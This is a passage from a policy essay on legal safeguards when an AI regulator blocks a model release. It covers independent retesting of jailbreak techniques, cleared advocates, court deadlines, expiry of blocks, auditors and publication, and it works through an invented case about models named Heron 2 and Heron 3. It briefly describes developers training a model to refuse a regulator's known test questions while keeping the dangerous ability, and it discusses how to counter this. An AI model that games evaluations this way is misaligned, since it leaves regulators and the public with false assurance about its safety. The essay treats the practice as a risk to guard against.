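She also needs enough attempts, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a technique works once in 20 tries on average. Ten attempts will all fail about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60), while 100 attempts will all fail less than 1 percent of the time. Even a hundred failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of 2 or 3 percent, which is enough for a criminal who can keep asking. Retesting is therefore better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out, also because it can cover only the techniques someone has thought of.

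Developers who know the regulator's questions could abuse the arrangement by training a model to refuse those questions without removing the underlying ability. The regulator can reduce this risk by disclosing the kind of danger and the result while keeping the exact questions secret and changing them regularly. The cleared tester can also hold a second set that neither side has seen. These measures don't fully solve the problem when a developer needs the details to fix the model. Anthropic's new filter in June worked well against the technique Amazon had reported, but nobody can infer from that how well it would work against the next one.

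It is less clear who should employ the tester. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills seem like natural candidates, but under the July FRONTIER bill the government would have licensed them, which might make them reluctant to embarrass it. Developers could instead hire the testers. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Those evaluators would still have a reason to please a client who might hire them again. Both problems would mostly be avoided if a court chose the tester from a list, the government paid, and the regulator couldn't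 cancel the tester's licence over an unwelcome finding.

Government evaluators inside a company, as in the SAFE draft, would at least know when the previews opened and what changed between versions. In Fenwick's case, an evaluator could have caught the mistake on the first day if the intelligence agency had let him see the chat. But he would have been questioning an order from the regulator he worked for. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote favourably of "truly independent monitors" within the companies. These could be better than government evaluators if Congress also let them tell someone when the regulator was wrong.

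### Someone to read and answer the file

An unclassified summary is the easiest of the added tools to adopt because it requires no new institution. The idea comes from the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the Oregon charity and from the British rule about giving suspects the gist of the case against them.

Summaries of secret evidence are easier to write for AI in one respect, because much of what a developer needs is technical and can often be separated from the source. This includes the model version, the type of misuse and whether the safeguards failed. If officials can't describe even the type of misuse, they should have to explain to the judge why not. Otherwise they will write that the model "poses a risk to national security", which a developer can't answer.

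Some cases will still depend on a detail that no summary can include. Britain's special advocates are the obvious model for those cases, and they would fit Justice Gorsuch's suggestion in the TikTok case. They would need some technical training or the help of an expert with a security clearance. They would also need to be cleared in advance themselves, since Fenwick can't wait three months for a background check.

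A company can arrange cleared counsel more quickly if it already has a lawyer with a security clearance. Large AI developers may be better placed than most CFIUS buyers, because some of them work for the armed forces and already employ people with clearances. But the government can revoke a lawyer's clearance, as it did Mark Zaid's. A standing panel of advocates seems safer, particularly if Congress requires a judge's approval before officials can remove a member. The executive would probably argue that the Constitution leaves that decision to the President.

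Intelligence agencies will object that each extra reader is another possible leak. This is a fair objection to showing the file to a whole legal team, but a weak one to showing it to a single advocate and a single tester. The tester may need only the instructions that the gang member pasted into the intercepted chat. Edward Snowden, who leaked US intelligence files, was a contractor with routine access, not a court-appointed advocate from outside.

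A subtler version of the objection is that when Fenwick repairs Heron 2, the gang will find that its technique no longer works and may guess that someone was listening. This is a real drawback of the repair, but a weak reason to keep the advocate out, because blocking the model would give the gang much the same warning.

### Who acts first, and for how long?

Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that, under the draft Anthropic circulated, the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a release. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, there must be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

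A court can apply a published threshold like that, and officials would have to produce evidence before doing any damage. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the bill would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Neely points out that a company drafting its own rules tends to choose requirements it can meet, and that much will depend on the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof. Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

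This draft would have caused some trouble in Fenwick's case, because the chat shows that a criminal has working attack code but not that 50 people are about to be hurt. A cautious judge might have allowed Heron 3's release, which would have been the right result for the wrong reason. If the gang had really used Heron 3, releasing it could have been disastrous.

Surveillance law has a reasonable compromise between speed and judicial review. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise a national security wiretap immediately but must apply to a judge within seven days. An AI regulator could likewise block a model immediately and have to justify the decision to a judge the following week. The government could act quickly, and the company would get a hearing without having to defy an order or find a cause of action.

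Congress would also have to set a deadline for the ruling. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case against the Pentagon and still took 200 days from filing to judgment. When a company challenges a directive to hand over foreigners' messages, a judge on the surveillance court has five days to decide whether the challenge is frivolous and, if it isn't, 30 days from receiving the case to rule on it, with extensions for good cause. AI cases could be harder because they might involve expert evidence, but 30 days seems a sensible starting point.

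Judges aren't experts on AI, and officials will say that a judge in a hurry is likely to get the decision wrong. The D.C. Circuit had roughly this concern when it let the Pentagon's judgment stand. An independent test weakens the objection, because a judge doesn't need to understand how a model works to see that officials tested the wrong version or that a rival model does the same thing. A test helps much less with a prediction about what a hostile group will do next year. Deference is more reasonable there, provided the officials have at least checked the facts behind the prediction.

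The rule for temporary restraining orders suggests that automatic expiry would help even if nobody sued. When a federal judge issues one without hearing the other side, it lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. The judge must put the reasons for any extension on the record. The export holding category that Mayer Brown proposed for AI lasts a year, which is a long time to keep a model off the market for a flaw its developer might fix in two weeks.

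Officials may renew orders out of habit. Presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. To prevent habitual renewals, the regulator could have to retest the model each time and answer whatever the company has said since the last renewal. After two renewals, the regulator might need a judge's agreement.

Expiry can also end a block too early, when the regulator has a good case but too few people to finish its work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal to let developers release a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline. The testing requirement would then depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet the deadline. The same objection applies to a 14-day block. It is a good reason to let the regulator renew a block on partial evidence, as long as it explains what work remains and when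 it will finish. It is also a reason to give the regulator enough staff, a need Congress was late to recognise with CFIUS.

Delay also hurts the government. In the invented case, the gang had Heron 2 for the 105 days that officials spent defending the wrong order.

### An auditor, two sets of committees and a publication date

All three main bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. This has an accidental advantage, because the Commerce Secretary can't stop an audit on security grounds. The kill switch bill would put Homeland Security in charge of the orders, and that department could shut out its own auditor. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. The Secretary there can keep some files from the auditor.

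Even at Commerce, the inspector general might not get the original chat from the agency that intercepted it. Congress could name one auditor for the whole regime and require every agency to give that auditor whatever it contributed to an order. The closest precedent is the council of inspectors general that oversees the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Agencies would resist, and the President could dismiss the auditor. GAO is better protected from dismissal but has less power to get intelligence records. A joint review by the auditor and GAO would be clumsy but harder to obstruct.

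The House sent the July FRONTIER bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*). The committees that handle a bill often later oversee the agency it creates. Neither is well placed to judge an intercepted chat, and the intelligence committees are not well placed to judge a software repair, so all of these committees should get the briefings. This arrangement follows the CFIUS statute, with two changes. The committees should hear about a block within days, not after the case is over, and the senior members of both parties should be able to ask about models the regulator approved, since those are unlikely to reach a court.

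State attorneys general, whom the President can't dismiss, could also look for wrongly approved models. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) explains that a June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have let them receive non-public information from audits and share in enforcement, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". They would still need clearances for anything classified, and giving 50 more offices access to a company's secrets would increase the risk of leaks, so Congress might prefer to start with a few.

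Finally, the regulator's rules should be public from the start, unlike the current framework. For publishing individual decisions, the 180-day limit on declassification reviews of surveillance court opinions is a useful precedent, though six months is slow for AI.

The regulator could often publish the technical part of a decision sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details, and a regulator could similarly publish its test once the developer had fixed the model. It would have to check other companies' models first, because a technique that no longer works on Heron 2 may still work on a competitor's model. The name of the informer or the method of interception could stay secret for much longer, because Fenwick and the public don't need to know either one to see that the regulator blocked the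 wrong model.
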